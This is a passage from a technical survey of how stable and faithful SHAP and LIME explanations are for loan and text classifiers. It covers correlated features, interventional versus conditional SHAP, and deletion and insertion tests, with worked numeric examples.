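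A large Jaccard distance can come from very small changes in the scores. Suppose two runs on a loan application give:

| Unit | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Employed = no | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| Income | 0.052 | 0.046 |
| Loan size | 0.050 | 0.048 |
| "behind on rent" | 0.048 | 0.050 |
| Years at address | 0.046 | 0.052 |

No score differs by more than 0.006 between the two runs, and the straight-line distance between the two columns of scores (the square root of the summed squared differences) is 0.009. But the top-three lists share only "employed = no", so their Jaccard distance is 0.8. The best summary of both runs is that employment mattered most and four other units mattered about equally, which a ranked list doesn't show. Such near-ties are likely to be common when a note has fifty words with small scores, which is another reason to score whole clauses.

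Other measures use the full ranking. Rank-biased overlap gives more weight to agreement near the top. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026), a study of LIME on document images, uses the average Spearman rank correlation over all pairs of runs. Spearman correlation gives no extra weight to the top, so changes in the order of dozens of negligible words can lower it even when the top-ranked units stay the same.

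### How often SHAP's top features change

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* measures how SHAP explanations change between runs on four tabular datasets with no text. It uses one seed for training the model and another for drawing the background rows, and varies each while holding the other fixed. Five runs for each seed give ten pairs of explanations to compare per test case. The models range from a decision tree to FT-Transformer, a neural network for tables.

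These are the results for FT-Transformer with KernelSHAP, when the model stayed fixed and each run drew a new random sample of 100 background rows:

| Dataset | Rows | Columns | Pairs with a different top three | Pairs with a different top feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% | 5.9% |
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% | 4.4% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% | 42.9% |
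| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | 24% | not given |

On the two small datasets, most changes affected only the second- and third-ranked features. On Give Me Some Credit, a dataset about serious late payment, the top-ranked feature often changed too.

The paper compares these changes with two random reference models. The first, for score sizes, draws pairs of random lists that each divide a total of 0.4 among the columns. The second, for rankings, shuffles a shared order randomly, making orders further from the original less likely. Changes in score size almost never exceeded the first reference, but changes in the top three often exceeded the second. The paper calls this contrast an illusion of stability.

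However, the two thresholds are not equally strict. For Give Me Some Credit, the formula gives a lowest size threshold of about 0.125, nearly a third of the total being divided. The threshold for the top three is below 0.5, the smallest possible change, so replacing a single column always exceeds it. The contrast is therefore partly due to the choice of thresholds. The percentages in the table do not depend on that choice, since they show only how often the top three changed.

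On the two small datasets, retraining generally changed the explanations more than the explainer did, though some models were exceptions. On the two large datasets, the explainer changed them more. A developer with a small training set may therefore gain little from a more precise explainer if the model will soon be retrained.

A confident prediction did not guarantee a stable explanation. The paper compares predictions of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1 with those between 0.4 and 0.6. Explanations were generally less stable for the uncertain predictions, but on Give Me Some Credit they were more stable for several kinds of model. Only 6.7% of borrowers in that dataset paid seriously late, so many predictions are probably close to zero, with feature scores so small that a little noise can change their order. The paper suggests that nearly equal scores may be the cause but does not test this.

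Two further results help separate the effect of the masks from that of the background rows. With ten columns or fewer, KernelSHAP's budget of 1,024 masks covered every possible mask, so only the background could vary. When the explainer used all the training rows on the Diabetes data, the top three stopped changing. German Credit has 16 columns and therefore 65,536 possible masks. With the full background, 9% to 13% of pairs still differed for the two neural networks, probably because the masks were sampled.

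A mixed classifier usually has far more than 16 units. The nearest comparison in the paper is a heart-rhythm dataset with 278 columns, where KernelSHAP used 1,024 masks and kept ten nonzero scores per explanation. The top three columns differed in 78% to 84% of pairs of runs, and two runs typically shared about half of their ten columns.

### Stability indices for LIME

*Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020) proposed two measures for repeated LIME runs. The Variables Stability Index (VSI) is the average share of selected units that two runs have in common. If two runs each select three units and share two, the VSI is 67 out of 100. The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) measures how often the 95% confidence intervals around each slope overlap between two runs.

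The test of the indices used loan data from Italian financial institutions and a boosted-tree model with 20 columns. Ten LIME runs, each limited to seven columns, gave consistent explanations with one choice of kernel width and regression penalty, and contradictory ones with another. Computing the indices took 10 to 12 seconds on a laptop.

The CSI can be high even when the slopes are imprecise. If the intervals are accurate and equally wide, two of them overlap about 99.4% of the time, whatever their width. Cutting the number of copies widens the intervals, so the slopes can vary much more from run to run while the CSI stays near 100. An analyst should therefore report the width of the intervals as well as the CSI.

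*Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) computed VSI for LIME on several datasets of business-process records, using two classifiers. LIME's stability with one classifier had a correlation of only about 0.43 with its stability with the other, so the test is worth repeating after changing the model.

### Intervals from a single run

*Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) introduced BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, which give each score an interval without repeated runs. Both methods treat the gap between the linear fit and the model's output as random error, and calculate how much uncertainty that error leaves in each slope.

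Slack and colleagues tested the intervals by computing 95% intervals from 100 altered copies and checking whether they contained the score from 10,000 copies. On two tabular datasets and a set of images, the intervals contained that score 91% to 97% of the time for BayesLIME and 88% to 98% for BayesSHAP. This is good evidence about sampling error, but the 10,000-copy score is a more precise estimate from the same method, so it still includes any error due to the masker, the kernel or the linear form.

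The same theory estimates how many copies are needed. If each unit has an even chance of being kept, the number for a 95% interval of ±W is roughly

$$n\approx\frac{4s^2}{\bar\pi\,(W/1.96)^2}$$

where s² is the average squared misfit and π̄ is the average weight of the copies. (Slack and colleagues call W the interval's width, but in their formula it is the distance from the centre to one end.) In the "either is enough" loan model, the equal-weight fit misses every output by 0.15. Estimating C's slope to within ±0.02 therefore takes about 860 copies, and ±0.01 takes about 3,500. Slack and colleagues found large differences between inputs, with some images needing 200 copies and others 5,000 for the same precision, so one fixed budget will not suit every application.

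They also reduced the number of model calls by choosing copies on which the linear fit was most uncertain. On photographs of French bulldogs, the fit settled after a couple of hundred calls instead of more than 1,000.

*BayLIME* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) steadies LIME in another way, by giving it prior knowledge about the scores. This makes repeated runs more alike, but part of the agreement comes from the prior, which is the same in every run. Slack and colleagues found that strong priors made their intervals inaccurate.

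### Small edits to the application

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measured how much an explanation can change when the input hardly does. For an input x and nearby inputs x′, they looked for the largest value of

$$\frac{\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x')\rVert}{\lVert x-x'\rVert}$$

which is the change in the scores divided by the change in the input. They applied this to LIME and SHAP on random forests trained on table columns, and to several explainers on images of handwritten digits. Some explanations changed dramatically when they added slight noise to a digit, although the predicted probability barely moved.

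This ratio can be high because of sampling noise rather than sensitivity to the input. If two runs on the same application differ by 0.01, an edit of size 0.001 gives a ratio of about 10 even if the edit has no effect. A search for the worst case will tend to find ratios inflated in this way. The same problem affects tests on text. *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (2025) warns that an earlier experiment with small text edits may have underestimated LIME's stability, and cites work on the noise in LIME's own sampling.

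*Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) gives some evidence on retraining, from text alone. It fine-tuned language models on ten-word sentences in which a single word decided the class, and explained them with layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the output back through the network and needs no random masks. The explanations were quite stable across training runs, but slightly less so when the words in each sentence were shuffled. Classifying real notes is much harder than this task, and the result does not cover SHAP or LIME. For SHAP on a mixed classifier, the nearest evidence is Burton and Al Moubayed's consistency test on job postings, where scores from the joint masker depended only a little on the training seed.

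### What more stability costs

The simplest remedy is to use more masks. *Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert and Lee, 2020) reports that the variance of the scores is inversely proportional to the number of masks, so halving the standard deviation takes four times as many model calls. An analyst can estimate the standard deviation by splitting one long run into batches. If ten batches of 500 masks give scores for C with a standard deviation of 0.02, the score from all 5,000 masks has a standard deviation of about 0.02/√10, or 0.006.

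Covert and Lee suggest stopping when the largest standard deviation is below 1% of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. This rule does not guarantee a stable ranking. In the loan example with five units, the gap is 0.254, so the run could stop with a standard deviation of 0.0025, which is larger than the 0.002 difference between neighbouring scores. *SHAP@k* (2023) addresses this by focusing the sampling on finding the top k features, though this can still take many calls when the features on either side of the cut-off are nearly tied.

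Paired sampling makes better use of the same number of model calls, so there is little reason to leave it out. For every mask, the explainer also runs its complement, which keeps exactly the units the mask removed, so every unit is present in half of the copies. On four datasets without text, Covert and Lee found that KernelSHAP needed 2.5 to 14 times fewer samples with pairing, averaging about nine times fewer. *Shapley Values* (2025) later proved that pairing improves KernelSHAP's estimates.

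More background rows also make explanations more repeatable. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) found steadier scores and rankings with larger backgrounds, and recommends using as many rows as is practical. On Give Me Some Credit, raising the number from 100 to 1,600 cut the share of FT-Transformer pairs with a different top three from 49% to 19%. The all-text classifier with 80 units took about 20 minutes per explanation with 100 rows, so 1,600 rows would take more than five hours. The other builds avoid most of this extra time by reusing stored language-model results.

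### Stable scores that are still wrong

Compressing the background takes less computation than enlarging it. K-means replaces the training rows with a small number of typical rows, and *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* finds that this removes most of the variation between runs. But it also changes what each prediction is compared with. On Give Me Some Credit, 78% to 90% of the k-means explanations had a different top three features from the explanation based on all the training rows. For the decision tree, 89% did, compared with 6% for random samples of the same size. Compress Then Explain, which picks rows to match the whole distribution, gave explanations closer to those from the full background than k-means did, with 16% having a different top three for the decision tree. However, its rankings varied about as much from run to run as those from random samples.

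Tuning LIME for stability carries a similar risk. *OptiLIME* (2020) selects the most stable explanation that reaches a minimum R². But R² can rise when the kernel widens, so meeting the minimum does not ensure that the explanation describes the model near the application.

An unstable method can still be the most accurate. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) compared LIME, SHAP and a third method on logistic regression and naive Bayes, simple models whose workings are known. LIME's explanations were the least robust to changes in the input but the closest to the models' true explanations.

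## Checking features that carry the same information

In a classifier that combines text and tabular data, the note often repeats information from a column. An applicant whose row has "employed = no" is more likely than others to mention losing a job, and in the diabetes readmission system, a program wrote every note from the structured record. When a column and a phrase carry nearly the same information, a model can rely on either one, and SHAP divides the credit between them. How it divides the credit depends heavily on how the masker fills in hidden columns and words.

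### Two ways to fill in an absent unit

If X is a random application from the data and S̄ is the set of absent units, the value functions of interventional and conditional SHAP are

$$v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr],\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

The marginal value function draws absent values from all applications, while the conditional value function draws them only from applications that match the one being explained on the kept units. The two functions agree if the units are independent. Sarpong and Commey point out that otherwise the functions give different Shapley values.

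Suppose a loan model ignores the note, and outputs 1 if "employed = no" and 0 otherwise. Half of all applicants are unemployed, half of all notes contain "lost my job", and 90% of the applicants who write the phrase are unemployed. For an applicant with both signs, the values are:

| Units kept | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C alone | 1 | 1 |
| T alone | 0.5 | 0.9 |
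| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley value of C** | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| **Shapley value of T** | 0 | 0.2 |

The two methods differ only in the row for T alone. Interventional SHAP fills in C from all applicants, half of whom are unemployed. Conditional SHAP fills in C from applicants who wrote the phrase, 90% of whom are unemployed, so it gives 0.2 to text that the model never uses.

This doesn't break the null player axiom, which gives zero to a unit that never changes v, because T changes v from 0.5 to 0.9. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) explain this with a similar example in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. But T doesn't change f, which is what most readers of a SHAP chart care about.

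### Two models that agree on every real application

Interventional SHAP has a different weakness. Suppose now that C and T always occur together, so every real application has both signs of unemployment or neither. Two loan models give these outputs:

| Signs present | Occurs in the data | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Yes | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C alone | No | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| T alone | No | 0.1 | 0.9 |
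| Both | Yes | 0.8 | 0.8 |

With "neither" as the background, C adds 0.7 to model A's output and T subtracts 0.1, whichever is added first. Interventional SHAP gives C 0.7 and T −0.1 for model A, and swaps these values for model B. An applicant scored by model B would learn that being unemployed slightly lowered the predicted risk. Yet the two models give the same output for each real applicant, so their explanations differ only because of off-data inputs.

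Conditional SHAP gives the same explanation for both models. If half of all applicants have both signs, the base value is 0.5. C and T each get 0.15, because keeping either one implies the other.

The interventional scores still describe the models correctly. Model A is 0.2 + 0.7C − 0.1T, where C and T are 1 if the sign is present and 0 if not. The difference between the models would matter if the applicants changed. Someone who lost a job and has since found another might have T without C, and model A would give them 0.1 while model B would give them 0.9. But both models fit the training data equally well, because 0.2 + aC + (0.6 − a)T fits every real application equally well for any a. The value of a depends on details of training, such as the penalty or the random seed.

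### The dispute over which is right

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) argue for conditional SHAP in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*. They warn that KernelSHAP's assumption of independent features can give very wrong explanations, even for a linear model, and they extend the method to handle dependent features. The best argument for their side, illustrated by the pair of models above, is that an explanation of a real decision should not depend on what the model would do with an application nobody would submit.

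Janzing and colleagues reply that a program's inputs cause its output, regardless of the causal relations between the things those inputs describe. They argue that to measure one input's effect, one should set it and let the others vary as they normally do, as interventional SHAP does. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional expectations and used the interventional version as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues consider the interventional version correct, so in their view, estimating the conditional version more accurately makes the explanations worse.

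They distinguish the value a program receives from the fact that value records. Overwriting the field with "employed = yes" changes only the field, whereas finding a job would also change what the applicant writes. In model A, overwriting the field lowers the score by 0.7, but if the applicant found work and no longer mentioned losing a job, the score would fall by only 0.6.

The experiments on each side do little to settle whether interventional or conditional SHAP is better, because each group treats its own version's values as correct. Janzing and colleagues tested both versions on linear models, using simulated data and measurements from smartphone sensors. They took the correct score for a column to be its coefficient times its distance from the average, and interventional SHAP came closer. But for a linear model, that formula is the interventional Shapley value. Aas and colleagues report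 more accurate approximations to the true Shapley values, but they define the true values as the conditional ones.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argue in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that the game-theoretic setup does not match how people use the scores. They advise against Shapley-based explanations except in narrow settings where the scores have a clear meaning. The two loan examples partly support this view, since one definition gives credit to text the model ignores and the other depends on loan applications that don't exist.

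*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that each definition suits a different question. Interventional SHAP is true to the model because it credits only the features the model uses, while conditional SHAP is true to the data because it spreads credit over all the features that carry the relevant information. The paper illustrates both cases with only tabular data.

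For the first, they trained a logistic regression on loans from the peer-to-peer lender LendingClub. They ranked each applicant's columns by SHAP value and replaced up to ten of them, in order, with the column's average. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further with the interventional ranking. As their discussion makes clear, this result was nearly guaranteed, because replacing a column with its average in a linear model changes the log-odds by exactly that column's interventional Shapley value. The example shows what interventional scores mean, but it isn't independent evidence that applicants should prefer them.

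For the second, they took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a Lasso, a linear regression that tends to keep one of several correlated columns and drop the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional SHAP. A biologist looking for genes to test would want the conditional ranking, since a gene that the Lasso happened to drop may still be one of the 40.

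Chen and colleagues also suggest using conditional SHAP to look for bias. They trained a linear model of five-year mortality on health-survey data from 25,535 people, using age, income, blood pressure and waist size but not body mass index. Conditional SHAP still gave body mass index credit because body mass index correlates with the other columns. It could likewise show that a model has indirect access to a sensitive attribute that the developers excluded, although Chen and colleagues note that an ordinary correlation analysis can also find stand-ins. A reader could easily mistake such a score for evidence that the model uses the attribute itself.

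Their distinction applies to the loan officer. An officer who has to say what drove this model's score needs interventional SHAP, while conditional SHAP is closer to what an officer needs to learn which parts of an application indicate risk. Interventional SHAP is true to the model, but that doesn't make the off-data outputs any more relevant to the applicant. If the interventional scores for C and T depend on such outputs, the officer should know that before quoting either score.

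### Conditional SHAP with free text

Conditional SHAP is hard to compute in practice for a mixed classifier, because it requires the likely values of any absent units given any kept ones. For numerical columns, Chen and colleagues list several ways to estimate these, such as assuming a multivariate normal distribution or training a neural network. Another method is to look up matching rows in the data, but even a large dataset often contains no match for a plausible combination. Matches are much rarer with text, because almost every note is unique.

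A language model can fill in masked words, but its output is conditional on the table's columns only if it receives them as input. Given only the rest of the note, it might produce "I started a new job" for an applicant whose row still has "employed = no". The note would then be coherent but contradict the table. To fill in a masked employment column, the masker would have to draw values from applicants with similar notes, which requires a second model to predict columns from text. Errors in either model affect the SHAP scores.

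Burton and Al Moubayed's joint masker does not attempt any of this, so its scores for mixed classifiers are not conditional SHAP values.

### Where LIME stands

Sarpong and Commey classify LIME by the distribution of its altered copies. The default distributions ignore the relationship between C and T, which makes LIME closer to interventional SHAP. LIME's copies can be even less realistic than SHAP's because its table explainer draws every column separately. Interventional SHAP copies all the absent columns from one background row, so those columns at least fit each other.

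For the model that ignores the note, LIME gives T a slope of 0 and C a slope of 1. C gets 1 instead of SHAP's 0.5 because LIME's slope compares "employed = no" with "employed = yes", while SHAP compares it with the average applicant. For model A, LIME gives C 0.7 and T −0.1, as interventional SHAP does. The kernel width doesn't affect these values because the model is an exact sum of the two effects.

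LIME's local R² for model A is 1, the best possible value, even though two of the four masks produce applications that never occur. A high R² therefore does not rule out this problem. If the sampler always kept or removed C and T together, the regression could not separate their effects, and LIME's small ridge penalty would split the 0.6 evenly between them.

### First-mover bias in boosted trees

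When two columns carry the same information, retraining the model can also change which one gets the credit. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, studied this in boosted trees, where each new tree corrects the errors left by earlier ones. If the first tree splits on one of two correlated columns, it removes part of the signal they share. Both columns are then less useful to the next tree, but the remaining errors make it slightly more likely to split on the column already in use. Over many trees, credit builds up on a column that may have been chosen for the first split by chance.

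They tested this on simulated data with five equally important columns, correlated at 0.9. As they added trees to a single model, importance became more concentrated on one of the five. When they spread the same number of trees over independently trained models and averaged the importances, the concentration did not grow. This supports their explanation, because the two setups differ in the sequence of corrections.

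Averaging over models helped much more on some data than on others. On simulated data with correlations of 0.9, a score for how consistently repeated runs ranked the columns was 0.958 for the usual single model, 0.938 for one very large model and about 0.978 for averages over models. On a breast cancer dataset, whose columns include the radius, perimeter and area of the same tumours, the score was 0.376 for the single model and 0.925 for the average. When the simulated relationships were non-linear, averaging helped only at correlations of 0.7 or more.

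All of this evidence comes from table columns. Something similar could happen in a stacked classifier whose final model uses boosted trees, since the trees could use either the text model's prediction or "employed" for early splits. It could also happen when a pipeline adds text vectors to the table.

### The Attribution Impossibility

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint from May 2026, the same three researchers (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads) make the much broader claim that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. They describe themselves as independent researchers. Their claim is about rankings of global importance, such as the average size of a column's SHAP values over many rows. A ranking is faithful if it matches the importances in the model, stable if it is the same for every retrained model, and complete if it orders every pair of features,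 with no ties.

To prove this, suppose one trained model relies more on C and another relies more on T. A complete ranking must put either C or T first, say C. If the ranking is also stable, it must put C first for both models, which makes it unfaithful to the model that relies more on T.

This argument needs only two models that use the features in opposite orders and the requirement that one ranking match both. It does not depend on correlation, SHAP or any property of boosted trees. In an appendix comparing the theorem with Arrow's result on voting, the preprint says that the impossibility is "just the definition of the Rashomon property", its name for the assumption that such models exist. A proof-checking program verified the formal results, but that shows only that they follow from their assumptions.

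The preprint also argues that correlation makes such pairs of models inevitable. If two features are exactly interchangeable and the training procedure treats them alike, each should rank higher in half of the trained models. This is plausible for two measurements of the same tumour but less so for C and T. A column and a phrase reach a mixed classifier in different forms and often through different networks, so the column might rank higher in every trained model.

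Correlated features can also have stable rankings if one matters more than the other. Caraker and colleagues found three correlated pairs in a real lending dataset, one with a correlation of 0.86, and the features in each pair kept their order. They also give formulas, which they call order-of-magnitude predictions, for how unevenly boosted trees divide their splits between correlated columns. At a correlation of 0.9, the basic formula gives a ratio of 5.3, but the measured ratios were between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth.

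### How often rankings change

*The Attribution Impossibility* surveys 77 public tabular datasets. For each one, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted-tree models with different seeds and looked at every pair of columns with a correlation above 0.5. They counted a dataset as unstable if any such pair changed order in more than 10% of the models. By this standard, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable.

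A dataset is counted if it has at least one unstable pair of columns, so datasets with many columns have more chances to be counted. The share counted was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 columns and 93% for the rest. The count also includes swaps between two negligible columns on the same basis as swaps between the two most important ones.

The 68% figure is not a lower bound, although Caraker and colleagues call it a conservative one because 20 models will often miss a pair near the 10% threshold. Their table gives a 32% chance of detecting a pair exactly at the threshold and a 60% chance for one at 15%, but their text gives both figures, in different passages, for a pair near the threshold. Errors also occur in the other direction. According to the same table, a pair with a true rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of crossing the threshold, so a dataset with 20 such pairs, if they were independent,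 would have a 79% chance of counting as unstable.

A simulated lending test examined individual decisions, which are closer to a loan officer's concern. It used 10,000 applications, with five correlated kinds of income and three other columns. For 43% of the 6,602 rejected applicants, the top reasons differed among the 25 models. The most common swap was between salary and bonus.

The only SHAP evidence on text is a test on newsgroup posts that used 1,000 word-frequency columns and 50 boosted-tree models. The top word was unstable for 60% of posts, and the top three words for 91%. But only two pairs of words changed order in more than 10% of models, and the least stable pair, "eternal" and "hell", had a correlation of 0.37. Caraker and colleagues say that most word pairs in this data are nearly independent. Shared information therefore seems unlikely to explain the unstable top words, and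 near-ties between small scores are a more likely cause.

The preprint also claims that conditional SHAP doesn't avoid the problem when two features have equal effects. Its experiment used the interventional mode of the SHAP software, as the preprint acknowledges, so it didn't test conditional SHAP. Two of the preprint's tables are also hard to reconcile. For a correlation of 0.9 and a difference of 0.2 between the two features' effects, one table gives a flip rate of 48% and the other gives zero.

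A linear model from Chen and colleagues' simulations shows what conditional SHAP would change. The model is f = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, every column has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and the input to explain is (1, 1, 1). Interventional SHAP gives x₂ and x₃ scores of 2 and 3. If those two columns have a correlation of ρ and x₁ is independent of them, the conditional scores work out at

$$\phi_2=2+\frac{\rho}{2},\qquad \phi_3=3-\frac{\rho}{2}$$

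At a correlation of 0.9, the conditional SHAP values are 2.45 and 2.55. If retraining swapped the two coefficients, the order would reverse under either definition, but the gap would be 0.1 with conditional SHAP and 1 with interventional SHAP. Both reversals are failures under the theorem because its criterion is only the order.

Most of the practical concern remains even if the theorem adds little. A ranking of one deployed model's inputs can be faithful and complete, but it is a mistake to present it as a fact about lending or to expect the same ranking from next year's model.

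### Scoring duplicates as one unit

If an analyst treats C and T as a single unit, the masker keeps or removes both together, so the model's outputs for copies with only one sign of unemployment no longer affect the explanation. The combined unit gets 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 in both model A and model B when the background is "neither". In the model that ignores the note, it gets 0.5 under either definition of SHAP. In the simulated lending test, treating all five kinds of income as a single unit would remove the swaps between salary and bonus.

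Aas and colleagues propose a related method that adds the scores within each group of dependent variables. In the two-unit loan examples, this gives the same totals, since 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 and 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. When other units interact with the group, the sum can differ from the score of a single combined unit.

The joint masker's tree never groups a clause with a column, so the analyst has to group the "employed" column with the matching clause by hand. The replacement values should also be consistent with each other. If the masker removes the clause about losing a job, it should set the column to a value that fits the remaining text.

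The analyst can show how the model uses each member of an important pair by reporting the four outputs alongside the combined score. This takes only four model runs if each absent unit has one fixed replacement. An output of 0 with neither, 1 with C alone, 0 with T alone and 1 with both would show that the model ignores the phrase. For models A and B, the four outputs would show that the separate scores depend on the two cases that never occur.

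### Averaging over models or changing the model

Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP values over independently trained models. Their method, DASH, trains 200 boosted-tree models with varied settings, keeps those that predict well, selects up to 30 that use different columns, and averages their SHAP values. Retraining one model with new seeds and averaging the SHAP values worked about as well on the simulated data and somewhat worse on the breast cancer data.

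Averaging shows which features this kind of model tends to use, not how the deployed model scored an applicant. If that model relies on C and the average gives C and T equal credit, the average is a wrong explanation of the decision. Averaging may also need many models. On a dataset of credit-card defaults, two monthly bill amounts with a correlation of about 0.95 still switched places in the feature ranking 16% of the time with averages over 25 models. Fine-tuning a language model 25 times to explain an all-text classifier would rarely be worth the expense.

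Changing the deployed model avoids the mismatch between the model and its explanation. In their gene experiment, Chen and colleagues replaced the Lasso with an Elastic Net, which adds a penalty on squared coefficients and so tends to spread weight across correlated columns. Interventional SHAP then recovered more of the 40 genes than with the Lasso. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while the calculations for conditional SHAP took six hours on a laptop.

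In the loan example, several models fit equally well, and training with a penalty on squared coefficients would produce the one with a = 0.3. Interventional SHAP would then give C and T 0.3 each, and an application with only one sign would score 0.5. The explanation would be faithful to the deployed model and less likely to change after retraining. This works most easily for a linear model on columns. A neural network has no single coefficient for the phrase "lost my job", so a penalty on its weights may not split the credit evenly.

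### Finding text that duplicates a column

The analyst first has to find the duplicates. Correlation can identify them when the text uses a fixed phrase. In the first example, where 90% of applicants who write "lost my job" are unemployed, C and T have a correlation of 0.8. But applicants describe the same event in many ways. Suppose half of all applicants are unemployed, and each of them uses one of ten phrases that employed applicants never use. If all ten are equally common, each has a correlation of only about 0.23 with the column, although together they fully determine its value.

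A better check is to train a small text classifier to predict each column from the note and measure its accuracy on held-out applications. If it predicts employment status much better than guessing the most common value, the notes duplicate that column. Deleting one clause at a time from a note then shows which clause reveals the status, and that clause is the one to group with the column.

Counting the real applications in which the column and the note disagree also helps. In the first example, 5% of applicants are unemployed but don't write the phrase, and another 5% write it while employed, so about 1,000 of 10,000 applications have exactly one of the two signs. The analyst can check the model's predictions for these people against what happened to their loans, so separate scores for C and T have some support in the data. If there are few or no such applications, the combined score is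 safer to report.

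## Testing an explanation by removing what it ranks highest

If an explanation ranks "lost my job" first, removing that phrase from the note should change the model's output more than removing another phrase. Removal tests check whether it does. An analyst can use them on any mixed classifier because they require only more runs of the model, not a known right answer.

### Deletion, insertion, comprehensiveness and sufficiency

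*RISE* (2018), a method for explaining image classifiers, introduced two curves that also work for words and columns. For the deletion curve, the tester removes the units one at a time, highest-ranked first, and records the model's score for its original prediction. If pₖ is that score after k of the M units have gone, the area under the curve is

$$\text{Area}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\frac{p_{k-1}+p_k}{2}$$

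A good ranking makes the score fall early, so a smaller area under the deletion curve is better. The insertion curve starts with every unit absent and adds the units back in the same order, so a good ranking makes the score rise early and a larger area is better.

For text classifiers, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined two simpler scores. Let r be the top-ranked part of the input x, and m the model's probability for the class it originally predicted. Then

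$$\text{comprehensiveness}=m(x)-m(x\setminus r),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=m(x)-m(r)$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop when r is removed, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop when only r remains, so lower is better. DeYoung and colleagues avoid picking one size for r by averaging each score with r set to the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens.

Other papers use the same names for different measures. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) counts how often the predicted class changes. Its sufficiency score is the share of cases where the class stays the same, so a higher score is better.

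### When a correct explanation scores zero

Suppose the "either is enough" loan application has ten units: C, T and eight that the model ignores. A correct explanation ranks C and T at the top. Deleting only C leaves the output at 0.8 because T is still in the note, so comprehensiveness for the top unit is zero. The output drops to 0.2 only when T is deleted too.

| Order of units | Comprehensiveness, top 1 | Comprehensiveness, top 2 | Sufficiency, top 1 | Deletion area | Insertion area |
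|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, T, then the rest | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.77 |
| C, the rest, then T | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Random (average) | 0 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

The explanation in the second row wrongly ranks T last. It still gets the best possible score on insertion and sufficiency, because C alone is enough to restore the output. Deletion detects the error, and scores the explanation worse than a random order even though it is half right. An analyst therefore needs to test both removing and adding features, at several values of k.

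Details of the averaging also matter when there are few units. With ten units, the top 1%, 5% and 10% all round up to one unit. The ERASER formula also counts a step at which nothing is removed, so the correct explanation averages 0.2. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* drops duplicate sizes and the empty step, which raises the average to 0.4.

### The random-order baseline

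Whether a comprehensiveness of 0.2 is good depends on how much the output falls when the tester removes random units. DeYoung and colleagues also scored random orders, averaging ten runs. LIME beat the random order on both measures on all seven text datasets. On e-SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, LIME's comprehensiveness was 0.437, compared with 0.081 for the random order. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about long passages, it was only 0.028, compared with 0.000, but the model used there was also much weaker.

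Their film-review results also show that the more convincing explanation can be the less faithful one. Attention weights, which come from inside the network, matched the passages people had marked as evidence better than LIME did. But removing LIME's top words lowered the model's confidence more (by 0.187, against 0.129 for attention).

These scores are suited to comparing explainers on one model but are a poor way to compare models. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) tested LIME and KernelSHAP on five language models and eight text datasets. LIME's comprehensiveness on BoolQ was 0.282 for Llama-2 7B and 0.603 for Qwen-3 8B. When they removed attention layers from Qwen-3 8B, LIME's score on a tweet-sentiment task rose from 0.228 to 0.300 with four layers removed, then fell to −0.013 with sixteen removed. Tropeano and colleagues suggest that this is partly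 due to changes in the model's confidence, which can't fall as far when it starts low.

### Gapped text

Deleting "lost my job" from "I lost my job in March" leaves "I in March". If the model's output then falls, the cause may be the missing evidence or the broken sentence.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, say that for one trained model, the removal certainly caused the drop. They object that people take the score to reflect what the model learned from its data. Suppose a developer trains BERT to judge the sentiment of single words, and a tester then replaces each word with a mask token. The model never saw a lone mask token in that training, so its output there depends largely on its starting weights, the random seed and other settings. Every explanation of the model then depends on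 that output.

Hase and colleagues compared ways of replacing removed tokens by removing random tokens from the inputs of BERT and RoBERTa classifiers and measuring how far accuracy fell. Accuracy fell least when they used mask tokens or stopped the network from attending to the removed tokens. Cutting the tokens out was up to 4.7 points worse. Having a language model fill the gaps was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method, although the filled text should read more naturally. Accuracy is an imperfect measure of how odd the altered inputs are, because a fluent filler word can also lower it by adding evidence for the wrong class.

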